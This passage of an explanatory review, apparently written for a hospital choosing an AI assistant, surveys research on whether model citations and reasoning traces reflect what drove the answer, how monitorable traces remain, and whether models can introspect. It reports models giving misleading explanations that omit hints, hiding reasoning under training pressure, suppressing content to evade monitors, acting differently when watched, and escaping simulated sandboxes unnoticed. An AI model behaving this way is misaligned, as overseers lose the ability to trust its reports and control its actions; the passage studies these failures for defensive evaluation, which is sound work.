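Frontier systems are much larger than the model in these tests. According to *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), commercial systems mostly cite as they write, or else select passages first and write only from those. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on research reports and found that even the strongest, with over 94% working links and over 80% relevant pages, had a factual accuracy of only 39% to 77%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were invented. These figures show how well commercial products cite, but they don't compare the two designs within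 one model.

On this evidence, the better design depends on the task. A carer who wants to see every relevant warning about warfarin needs coverage, which favors post hoc citation. Someone checking a single claim before publication may accept fewer citations if nearly all are right, as they were with CoT Citation on FEVER. The hospital also wants to know whether the assistant's answers depend on the passages it retrieves, but Saxena and colleagues did not measure faithfulness.

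### When a citation is faithful

Wallat and colleagues give a definition with three conditions. A citation of document *a* for statement *s* is faithful if:

- *a* is one of the documents the model retrieved as context,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

The second condition is citation correctness in the ordinary sense, and most evaluations test nothing beyond it. Wallat and colleagues regard post hoc citations as unfaithful by design, whereas a citation the model writes with its answer may be faithful but is not guaranteed to be.

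Their verdict on post hoc citation is a little stronger than their definition supports. If the assistant answers without seeing any passages and an auditor then finds passage 2, the citation fails the first condition. But suppose the assistant reads the five passages and relies on passage 2, and an auditor later matches the sentence to passage 2 because the wording is similar. The citation meets all three conditions, but only by luck, because the auditor had no information about what caused the answer. An auditor that reruns the model with passages missing, as ContextCite does, can choose a citation based on how each passage affects the answer, so it depends less on luck.

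### The planting test

If a model cites the passage it used, a few stray words in some other passage shouldn't move the citation. Wallat and colleagues built a test on this idea, and Khan and Bhuyan repeated it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights. One of their cases went as follows:

1. The model received five passages and the question of who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger, which says so.
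2. The researchers copied four words from the model's own sentence, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4. This passage summarizes the plot of a Batman television episode and mentions neither Ledger nor the film.
3. They asked the same question again with the same prompt. Passage 1 was still there, unchanged.
4. They found the sentence in the new answer that matched the original claim and checked its citation. The model again named Ledger, but now cited passage 4.

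The citation had followed the wording, so it was poor evidence of where the answer came from. A reader who opened passage 4 would find the right name next to the right verb and might be satisfied. This doesn't prove that the model knew the answer from memory, because it could have read the fact in passage 1 and then cited passage 4.

The original test, in 2024, used Command R+, a 104-billion-weight model that Cohere had trained to give cited answers. When Wallat and colleagues planted words in a relevant passage that the model had not cited, it cited that passage 57% of the time. The rate was 55% for passages it had cited for something else and 12% for random passages. The often-quoted figure that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised comes from this test.

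That figure is now mostly of historical interest. It covers only the 63% to 70% of answers in which the original statement reappeared, and it comes from a setup meant to provoke the failure. Command R+ is also an imperfect example of generation-time citation. Its standard procedure predicts which documents to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes a version with them, so it has already written the answer when it adds the citations.

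### What the missing control changed

Wallat and colleagues reported how often the model cited the altered passage. They didn't report how often it would have cited the same passage with nothing planted in it. Khan and Bhuyan added this control and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

For a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited for the claim, the second term is zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input exactly. The model always picks its most probable next token in these tests, so it gives its original answer again. The raw rates for this version of the test therefore need no adjustment. They were 14.0% on Natural Questions (52 of 371 claims), 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web text and has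 longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't say which difference explains its low rate.

In the control, with nothing planted, the models also rarely cited random passages taken from other questions (17 of 7,625 cases).

The control overturns only the raw rates for passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Counting any citation of such a passage, anywhere in the new answer, gave rates of 79% to 90%. These rates are not evidence of post-rationalisation, because the researchers picked passages that the answer already cited, so the rate with nothing planted is 100%. Subtracting that baseline gives a negative number on every dataset. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim in question, they found a real effect of 11 to 20 points, although three of the four samples were small.

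Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading of the main result, in which a model that cites the doctored passage is just following instructions clumsily. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passages, and the planting puts the words of the claim in the doctored passage. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how many cases fit this reading. The Ledger case fits it badly, because four words that don't name a role or film don't answer the question.

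### Training on correct answers

Three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, were built from the same model as Khan and Bhuyan's main model. Their developers trained them further by rewarding correct final answers and, for R-Search, some intermediate steps. If better answers came with more honest citations, the agents should follow planted words less often than the model they were built from.

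The agents were not significantly less likely than the original model to follow the planted words. Across the twelve comparisons, their rates differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search followed the planted words more often than the original model did (5.9% of cases against 2.9%).

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. It could easily have missed a fall from 14% to 11%, but it would probably have detected a fall to 7%, so a halving of the problem is unlikely. The researchers also gave every model the same five passages, whereas the agents normally run their own searches and might cite differently when they do.

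Since the agents' reward ignores citations, Khan and Bhuyan propose running the planting test during training and penalizing the model when its citation follows the planted words. SelfCite addresses the same problem by rewarding influential citations. But the planted words always come at the end of a passage, so a model could avoid Khan and Bhuyan's penalty by learning to discount the ends of passages, without citing any more honestly than before.

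### Answers that ignore the passages

The planting test shows that a citation can change while the answer stays the same. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes a newer test of whether the answer came from the retrieved passages. The researchers change a fact in every passage and ask the question again. The model relied on the passages if it gives the changed fact, and on memory if it gives the original.

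In one case, the researchers changed the date of the first iPhone's release to 1967 in all the passages, and the model answered 1967. In another, the passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model gave the correct year, 1977, and still cited three of the passages.

Among the claims that the test could classify, the share from memory in Qwen models ranged from 1.2% in one with half a billion weights to 13.3% in one with 14 billion. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 15.7%. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. The hospital would most like models to leave out the citation when they answer from memory, and these models rarely do.

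The measured rates depend heavily on small details of the test. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true date in a heading. Fixing this cut one model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rates above come from moving dates by 18 to 40 years. Moving them by only 2 to 5 years lowered the 14-billion-weight model's rate to 8.5%. The smaller changes give the fairer estimate, because a model should reject an absurd date.

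These rates are well below 57% partly because the tests detect different failures. A model can rely on the passages and still cite the wrong one, which counts against it in the planting test but not here.

Checking citations afterwards did not reveal which answers came from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested several small models that judge whether a passage supports a claim, and these models did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from answers based on the passages. ContextCite did no better on the one model they tried it on. Abbas and colleagues argue that support checks must fail because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because in the test the cited passage gave a different date from the claim in every case, and the checkers still missed it. A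 stronger checker might catch such contradictions, but they would not exist without the edits.

### Inside the model

If citing and answering are separate processes, the citation could easily be wrong even when the answer is right. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether it adds a citation. For example, they gave the model a one-sentence document, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and asked for the capital of Uganda. Then they repeated the question with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. The model tended to cite only the relevant document.

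Their method, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into the other and measures how far the behavior changes. Here the behavior is the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one activation from the relevant run raises the −2 to 1, the score is 3/6, so that activation restores half of the difference.

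The activations at the word "Uganda" in the question were among the most influential. The question is identical in both runs, but these activations differ because the model has already processed a document that either mentions Uganda or doesn't. Patching them could restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks a name in the question as one that appeared in the document, and that later layers use this mark to determine whether to cite. Many components contribute to the decision. Disrupting one important component removed more than 60% of the citing behavior, but no component could produce a citation alone.

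If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there, the activations at the answer should be among the most important to the decision to cite. They had some effect, but they weren't among the most important. The decision seems to depend heavily on whether the question and the document mention the same thing. The warfarin question and passage 2 both name the two drugs, so a rule like this would produce a citation whether or not the assistant had used the warning.

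The researchers could also control whether the model cited its sources. Increasing the strength of the components they had found by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening the most important ones removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. This is further evidence that the model produces citations and answers through partly separate processes. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. They also studied a single small model, mostly with one document at a time. When they tried the same adjustment on questions with several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right ones rose from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

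### Writing pages that attract citations

If citations depend on wording and matching names, the author of a web page can influence them without making the page more reliable. Van Dort and Heuss warn that knowing what triggers a citation could help people promote particular claims. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a fast-growing industry already advises publishers on how to earn citations from AI search engines, for instance by adding summary boxes and lists of common questions.

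The evidence that such advice works is limited. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) identified 113 pairs of pages from searches by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, in which both pages seemed to support the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair both as continuous prose and as structured text with headings and lists, and kept the rest of the model's input the same. The structured version received about half a citation more per answer than the prose version, but the total number of citations didn't rise. It remained unclear whether the structure made the model more likely to cite the page at all.

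A page's position in the search results affected its chance of being cited less than the raw citation rates suggest. GPT-5.4 cited 85% of pages that first appeared at the top of the results and 43% of those in fifth place, but when Selvam and Ghosh swapped two pages, the higher place raised the citation rate by only 8 percentage points in one experiment and made no difference in another. *What Drives AI Citations?* likewise finds that page properties leave most of the variation in citations unexplained. Publishers can probably shift some citations towards themselves, but nobody has shown a reliable way to do so.

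### An experiment on frontier models

None of these studies establishes which design cites more faithfully in a current frontier model. The tests of faithfulness on recent open models stopped at 14 billion weights, and the GPT-5.4 experiment measured which pages received citations, not which ones the model relied on. The substitution test used by Abbas and colleagues could be extended to answer the question. It doesn't need access to a model's activations or probabilities, so outsiders could run it on any commercial model that lets them supply the passages:

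1. Collect questions whose answers contain a value that also appears in the retrieved passages, such as a dose or a date. Have the model answer each one with citations.
2. Remove the citations from a copy of each answer and have post hoc systems add their own, so that both designs cite exactly the same sentences. One system should look for passages that support the sentence, and another should rerun the model to find the passages that influenced it.
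3. Change the value slightly in every passage and title, and ask again. This separates the answers that depend on the passages from those that come from memory.
4. For answers that depend on the passages, change the value in one passage at a time to find out which of them matter.
5. Score each design on coverage, on whether its sources support the statements, and on how often it cites a passage that changed the answer. Count it as a failure of faithfulness when a design cites any passage for an answer from memory.

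Every condition needs several runs, because Selvam and Ghosh found that GPT-5.4 reversed 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a page when it simply answered again. By a standard calculation, distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 claims per design, roughly the number Abbas and colleagues got from 800 questions.

The hardest part may be that strong models notice the edits. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model Abbas and colleagues tested reported the false date from the passages but also gave the true one and objected that the source looked wrong. Smaller models in the same family almost never did this. Making the edits smaller reduced such objections to 8% of cases, but a frontier model may object more often, and those answers would have to be counted separately.

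If frontier models cite passages for answers from memory as readily as small models do, and a post hoc system identifies the influential passages as well as the models do, faithfulness is no reason to prefer generation-time citation, and the hospital should choose the post hoc design for its better coverage. The hospital would have good reason to want the models' own citations, even with somewhat lower coverage, if the models leave answers from memory uncited or identify the influential passages more reliably than any outside system can.

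## Does shown reasoning match what drove the answer, and will it last?

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether a model cites the passage it used by altering a passage and checking whether the citation moved. Researchers test reasoning traces in a similar way. In a hint test, they ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether the trace mentions the cue.

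Suppose the warfarin question is multiple choice, and the assistant correctly answers that the patient should avoid ibuprofen. A tester then adds a line saying that a professor of medicine believes ibuprofen is safe here. If the assistant now chooses "safe" consistently over many runs, the added line changed its answer. A faithful trace would mention the professor. If the trace instead justifies the answer by the size of the dose and leaves the professor out, it is unfaithful, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the dose did not affect the answer.

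The tester knows one true cause of the answer because they put it there, and they don't need access to the model's activations. But the test covers only that cause, so a trace that mentions the professor may still leave out many other influences.

Young (2026) gives a short history of such tests in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that biased features of a prompt could influence a model without appearing in its reasoning. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues kept the question the same but cut short, corrupted or paraphrased the written reasoning, and measured whether the answer changed. Models could still reach correct answers, which suggests that some of the written reasoning was rationalization. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave misleading hints to models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and found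 that the models acknowledged the hints at rates as low as 25%.

Turpin's and Chen's teams looked for influences on the answer that were missing from the trace, while Lanham's team tested whether the trace influenced the answer at all. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. In the thyroid experiments by Bürger and colleagues, the model needed its trace to reach the diagnosis, yet the trace left out the effect of the patient's sex. The opposite also happens. Young reports that Boppana and colleagues (2026) used probes to show that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer contributes to it.

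### What the trace contains and the answer leaves out

Many models now produce a long reasoning trace and a short answer, and users may see only the answer. Young compared the two in 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of misleading hint. The hints included claims that the wrong option came from a professor, from the model's own earlier answer, or from confidential information such as a leaked answer key. Of about 35,000 responses, Young kept the 10,506 in which the model chose the wrong option the hint pointed to. A program then searched the trace and the answer separately for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked".

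| Trace mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In more than half of all these cases, only the trace mentioned the hint. When the trace mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time.

The hint appeared only in the trace in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. With GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of traces contained a keyword, but none of the 819 answers did. The kind of hint also mattered. When models followed the professor, 58.8% of cases had a keyword in both the trace and the answer, and 2.4% had one in neither. When they followed a hint about their own earlier answer, only the trace mentioned it in 72.2% of cases. Part of the difference may be that deferring to an expert is a respectable reason to give a user,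 unlike using a leaked answer key.

Keywords are only a rough guide, though. "Source", "pattern" and "consistent" all occur in ordinary reasoning, and a trace of several thousand tokens is far more likely than a short answer to contain one by accident. A trace also counts as acknowledging the professor if it mentions the professor's view only to dismiss it. But a paraphrase such as "the person asking seems knowledgeable" doesn't count, because it contains no keyword. Young considers the net effect uncertain. In a companion study, the choice of classifier alone changed measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

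The rule for selecting cases is also a problem because it is based only on the final answer, so a model counts as influenced even if it would have chosen the same wrong option without the hint. Such cases would often contain no mention of the hint, since it made no difference. Some of the 11.8% may therefore be coincidences, and the share of real influences that appear nowhere could be lower. It could also be higher if enough of the keywords in the traces were accidental.

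Young suggests that the gap between the trace and the answer is a by-product of training. If rewards depend only on whether the answer is correct, a model may keep the hint in its trace, where it is useful, and drop it from the answer, where it could look suspicious. But training on people's ratings of answers seems a likelier cause, because it would penalize answers that look suspicious, while a reward for correctness alone doesn't. Brevity could also produce much of the gap, because a two-sentence answer has little room for anything but its main reason.

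### Which text to show and which to check

An auditor should read the raw trace if it can get it. In Young's data, an auditor that read only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in two-thirds of the cases. An auditor that read only the traces would have missed the hint in 48 cases, out of more than ten thousand, where only the answer mentioned it.

The carer, like most people, is unlikely to read several thousand tokens of reasoning about warfarin, and a provider's summary may drop the one remark that mattered. It would help the carer more if the answer itself mentioned anything that had influenced it, such as "you told me that a professor considers this safe, and I have relied on that". A developer could train a model to do this, because a tester who plants a hint knows what the answer should mention.

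Training the trace to look better is riskier. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that penalizing bad reasoning too strongly can lead a model to hide that reasoning instead of abandoning it. OpenAI has committed to not applying such pressure directly to its frontier models' traces. This policy favors a division of labor in which developers polish the answer for users and leave the trace alone for auditors. The hospital should therefore ask its supplier for raw traces and shouldn't assume that an answer gives all the reasons behind it.

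### Easy hints and hard problems

Defenders of reasoning traces reasonably object that a model can adopt a professor's opinion in a single pass, so the argument from necessity doesn't apply to these tests. Hint tests are also artificial, since few people attach a leaked answer key to a question. In real use, a monitor mostly looks for behavior that tends to take many steps, such as planning to exploit a flaw in the scoring.

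Researchers at METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that traces can be informative even when they are unfaithful. Young's results fit this view. The models' answers contained misleading accounts, but 88% of the traces contained a word that could have alerted a monitor.

The reply works well for long plans. It is less reassuring for the hospital, because the influences most likely to spoil an answer about warfarin are small and simple, such as an outdated leaflet among the passages or a carer who sounds sure of the wrong answer. A planted hint from a professor is a fair substitute for these in a test.

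The reply also depends on which tasks are hard for a model, and this changes as models learn to do more in a single pass.

### Capability without visible reasoning

A monitor can count on finding a piece of reasoning in the trace if the model has to write it down and has little control over how it does so. Researchers track the first condition by measuring no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do when it has to answer immediately, without visible reasoning. They track the second by measuring controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the content or style of its trace. If either rises, the trace in principle becomes less dependable.

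OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, studies what drives both. It finds that no-CoT capability improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text during pretraining, the initial training on a vast body of writing:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing at random among eight options. If that probability rises to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4.

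A plausible reason for the link is that people often write down a result without the working. To predict that result, a model has to do some of the working inside its layers, so training it to predict better also trains it to calculate without writing out the steps.

In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, posted on December 5, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and monitorability are strongly correlated, and asks all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. A correlation across models can't separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of everything else that improved at the same time. But if the link is causal, it will be hard to avoid, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. To keep its models dependent on their reasoning traces, a company would have to give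 up some general ability.

OpenAI also finds that some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without a chain of thought. It calls both of its measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, published its own measurements in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics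 competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

Both times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics may be a favorable case, since a model can recall a theorem that a student would have to work out. The result also concerns what Astra can do when it isn't allowed to write, and when it is allowed, it may still write out its working even if it doesn't need to. But a monitor can no longer infer that a short, tidy trace for a 40-minute problem contains the reasoning that solved it.

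### The dispute over Astra

Astra was controversial before AISI published anything. On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had built the model with a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. A looped transformer sends its activations through some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. If a model has 60 layers and runs 40 of them twice, its activations go through 100 layers, but the company stores weights for only 60. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model and lets the model think more before it writes anything. "Neuralese" is the researchers' name for reasoning that stays inside a model in a form people can't reliably read.

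Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was just as alarmed. Hashim reports that some critics objected more to the precedent than to the model. They think no company should give up any monitorability for performance, because doing so weakens the norm for everyone else.

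OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring reasoning traces. He defended Astra by saying that its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, a comparison Sheffield and colleagues quote. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and could do little in one step. If Astra can do at most twice as much, it still has to write down a lot of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that OpenAI used recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, also reports that Pachocki said OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable.

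The two sides agreed on more than their argument suggested. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki had warned against a race into unmonitorability and co-authored the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. Constantin adds that the EU's code of practice turns this request into a report to the EU's AI Office. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), published the day after Astra's release on September 3, raises the broader worry that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. If so, the evidence that they are safer will also become harder to check.

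AISI's figures, which came three months later, show a big jump from 6 minutes to 40, which supports the critics about the direction of change. They don't refute Pachocki's number, because depth and difficulty are different. A model with twice the depth may solve problems that are much more than twice as hard if better pretraining has taught it to use each layer well, so a limit on depth guarantees less than it seems to. AISI compared whole models, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the jump came from looping and how much from pretraining.

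Pachocki's argument still has force for long tasks. Forty minutes of competition mathematics is a lot to do without notes, but agents increasingly carry out tasks with far more steps, and Astra probably still depends on its notes for those.

### Control over the trace

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported encouraging results on controllability. It introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that each combine an ordinary test problem with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. A model's score is the share of its traces that comply. Across 13 reasoning models, scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%.

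*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the paper behind the announcement, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" when reasoning about genetics, only 5% of the time. Models follow such instructions much better in their answers, so misunderstanding the instructions doesn't explain the failures. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them that the trace was being monitored raised their scores only slightly.

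Larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect of size tapered off. Longer reasoning reduced control. Reward training also reduced it, at least in one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, whose score fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on mathematics.

OpenAI acknowledged that following a user's instructions is only a stand-in for the real concern, whether a model with bad aims of its own could keep them out of its trace. It proposed using the score as an early warning and began publishing it for new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also said it didn't know why control over the trace was so low or whether it would stay low.

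By November, OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle had found that both reward training and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. This seems to contradict the OLMo result, but both could be true. OLMo's rewards were for mathematics, and rewards that cover a wider range of instructions might well teach a model to follow instructions in its trace too. If so, controllability depends on what developers reward, and a low score for one generation of models is weak evidence that the next will also score low.

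AISI tested whether models can control their traces by asking them to leave out specified content. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up when the trace ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI limits this finding to tests with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

### Which kinds of control matter

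A single score for controllability may combine largely unrelated abilities. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) divides the instructions into three kinds. Addition instructions ask the model to put something into the trace, such as a number before each sentence. Style instructions ask it to change the trace's form, for instance by writing in Spanish. Suppression instructions ask it to leave something out, such as a given word. A model would need something like suppression, rather than the ability to number its sentences, to hide its reasons from a monitor.

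They compared 12 models on eight such tasks, using rank correlations, which run from −1 (the models' order on one task is reversed on the other) to 1 (the order is the same on both). The six addition and style tasks had an average correlation of 0.61 with one another, and the two suppression tasks had a correlation of 0.74. The average correlation between the two groups was −0.29, so models that were good at adding things were, if anything, slightly worse at leaving things out.

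Models with more control over addition and style were mostly easier to monitor, while those with more control over suppression were sometimes harder to monitor. Van Deventer and colleagues recommend reporting suppression separately.

This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is thin. With only 12 models, a rank correlation must be beyond about ±0.59 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and −0.29 is well short of that. Two tasks are also a small sample for measuring suppression. More capable models may both follow instructions better and write clearer traces, which would link control with monitorability even if neither affected the other. One result they cite also doesn't fit their division neatly. Haskins and colleagues (2026) found that some kinds of control, including adding a prefix to each sentence, predicted which models would obscure their reasoning after training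 on documents about monitoring.

Their scores show that low control isn't universal. Qwen3-32B averaged 7.8% across the eight tasks and OLMo-3.1-32B averaged 2.9%, but GLM-5.2, a much larger model, averaged 50%. These scores include credit for partial compliance, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Van Deventer and colleagues also attribute part of the low scores, mainly on addition and style, to habit rather than inability, so a low score may understate what a model could do.

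### When the monitor sees only actions

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), monitors typically review an agent's actions together with its reasoning. If reasoning traces become less useful, monitors will have to rely more on the other evidence that AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions, such as a system's actions and outputs.

AISI also tested a monitor that was given only a model's actions. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, whose developer AISI did not disclose.

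The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Even so, actions alone seem to be getting less informative at the same time as traces are. The test doesn't show how many of these escapes a monitor with access to the trace would have caught, and a hospital would need that figure to decide how much a trace is worth.

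AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Developers may be able to reverse some of it. When Anwar and colleagues trained three damaged models to produce informative traces, monitorability improved in all three.

### Measurements that would justify relying on a trace

No single number can show that a trace is dependable, but a few measurements together could make a reasonable case for a particular use. The most direct is how well a monitor performs when it reads the trace. *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor flags by the share of good cases that it lets through. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of good ones scores 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. One that flags everything scores 0, because it lets no good case through, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores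 0.25. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because, if only 4% of answers were bad, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 96% of the time.

The score means little unless it is compared with the same monitor's score when it sees only the actions and the answer. If that score is 0.80, the trace adds only 0.055, and the hospital would lose little without it. If it is 0.40, the trace accounts for more than half of the full score, and its decline would be serious.

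*Monitoring Monitorability* uses three types of test. Intervention tests change something in the input, as a hint test does, and check whether a monitor can detect the effect. Process tests check whether it can tell how the model reached its answer, and outcome-property tests check whether it can detect some feature of the result, such as a program that cheats. The hospital should care most about intervention tests, with the hints replaced by things that happen on its wards, such as an outdated dosing table among the passages or a note from a senior doctor that contradicts the passages. The hospital needs repeated runs to establish that the change affected the answer. OpenAI's researchers released most of the original tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), along with a filter that makes intervention-test results less sensitive to questions on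 which random variation obscures the effect.

The hospital should also test whether the model needs its trace for its work there, by having it answer the same questions without one. If accuracy is 85% with a trace and 80% without, as few as 6% of the correct answers may depend on the written reasoning (0.05/0.85). A clean trace would then be weak evidence that nothing else influenced the answer. If accuracy falls to 20% without a trace, most of the correct answers depend on it, and it is much harder for the model to have done the main reasoning outside it. Developers could help by publishing a no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time limit for each model and kind of task, and by reporting control over suppression separately.

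A poor result can mean that the trace lacks the information or that the monitor failed to extract it, a shortfall that Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. These causes call for different remedies, and running a stronger monitor on the same traces helps to tell them apart. If the stronger monitor does much better, the hospital needs a better auditor. If it does no better, the problem is more likely to be in the traces.

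AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, so the tests should look as much like ordinary use as possible, and some should use real records. The number of cases matters too. If a monitor detects all 300 planted influences, the hospital can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of influences of that kind. That result doesn't cover influences that nobody thought to plant, or the next version of the model, which would need to be tested on another 300 cases.

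## Does a model know itself better than an outside auditor does?

In a hint test, an outsider plants an influence and looks for signs of it. The hospital could also ask the assistant whether it relied on passage 2. The reply deserves extra weight only if the assistant has privileged access, a way of learning about its own workings that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which a hungry person feels and everyone else has to infer.

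Barez and colleagues state the privileged access hypothesis for language models. Under this hypothesis, a model interpreting itself can, with the right prompting or training, reach internal variables and intermediate steps that nobody can reliably recover from its behavior alone. An auditor that never consults the target model would then miss information. If the hypothesis is false, the hospital should judge a model's account of itself as it would judge anyone else's account of the model.

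The hypothesis compares the model with an outsider who sees only its behavior. A developer's auditor may also read the model's activations, so a model could pass this test even if such an auditor could find all the information the model has about itself.

### Predicting the target's next answer

Nobody can look up the true reasons for a model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related questions, a property called simulatability. Their test has four steps:

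1. The target model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar question from the same dataset, usually one in which at most two facts about the patient differ.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both questions and the target's first answer. It guesses the target's second answer, once without the explanation and once with it.
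4. The target answers the second question, and the researchers check both guesses.

Suppose the warfarin assistant advises against ibuprofen and explains that painkillers of that type raise the risk of bleeding. A predictor could then expect it to advise against naproxen, which is the same type of painkiller. If the assistant instead cites a warning in passage 2, a predictor would expect the answer to change when someone removes the warning. But an assistant that answers from memory would still advise against ibuprofen, so its explanation would have misled the predictor.

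The researchers measure how much of the possible improvement the explanations deliver:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, or 0.30. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they made predictions worse.

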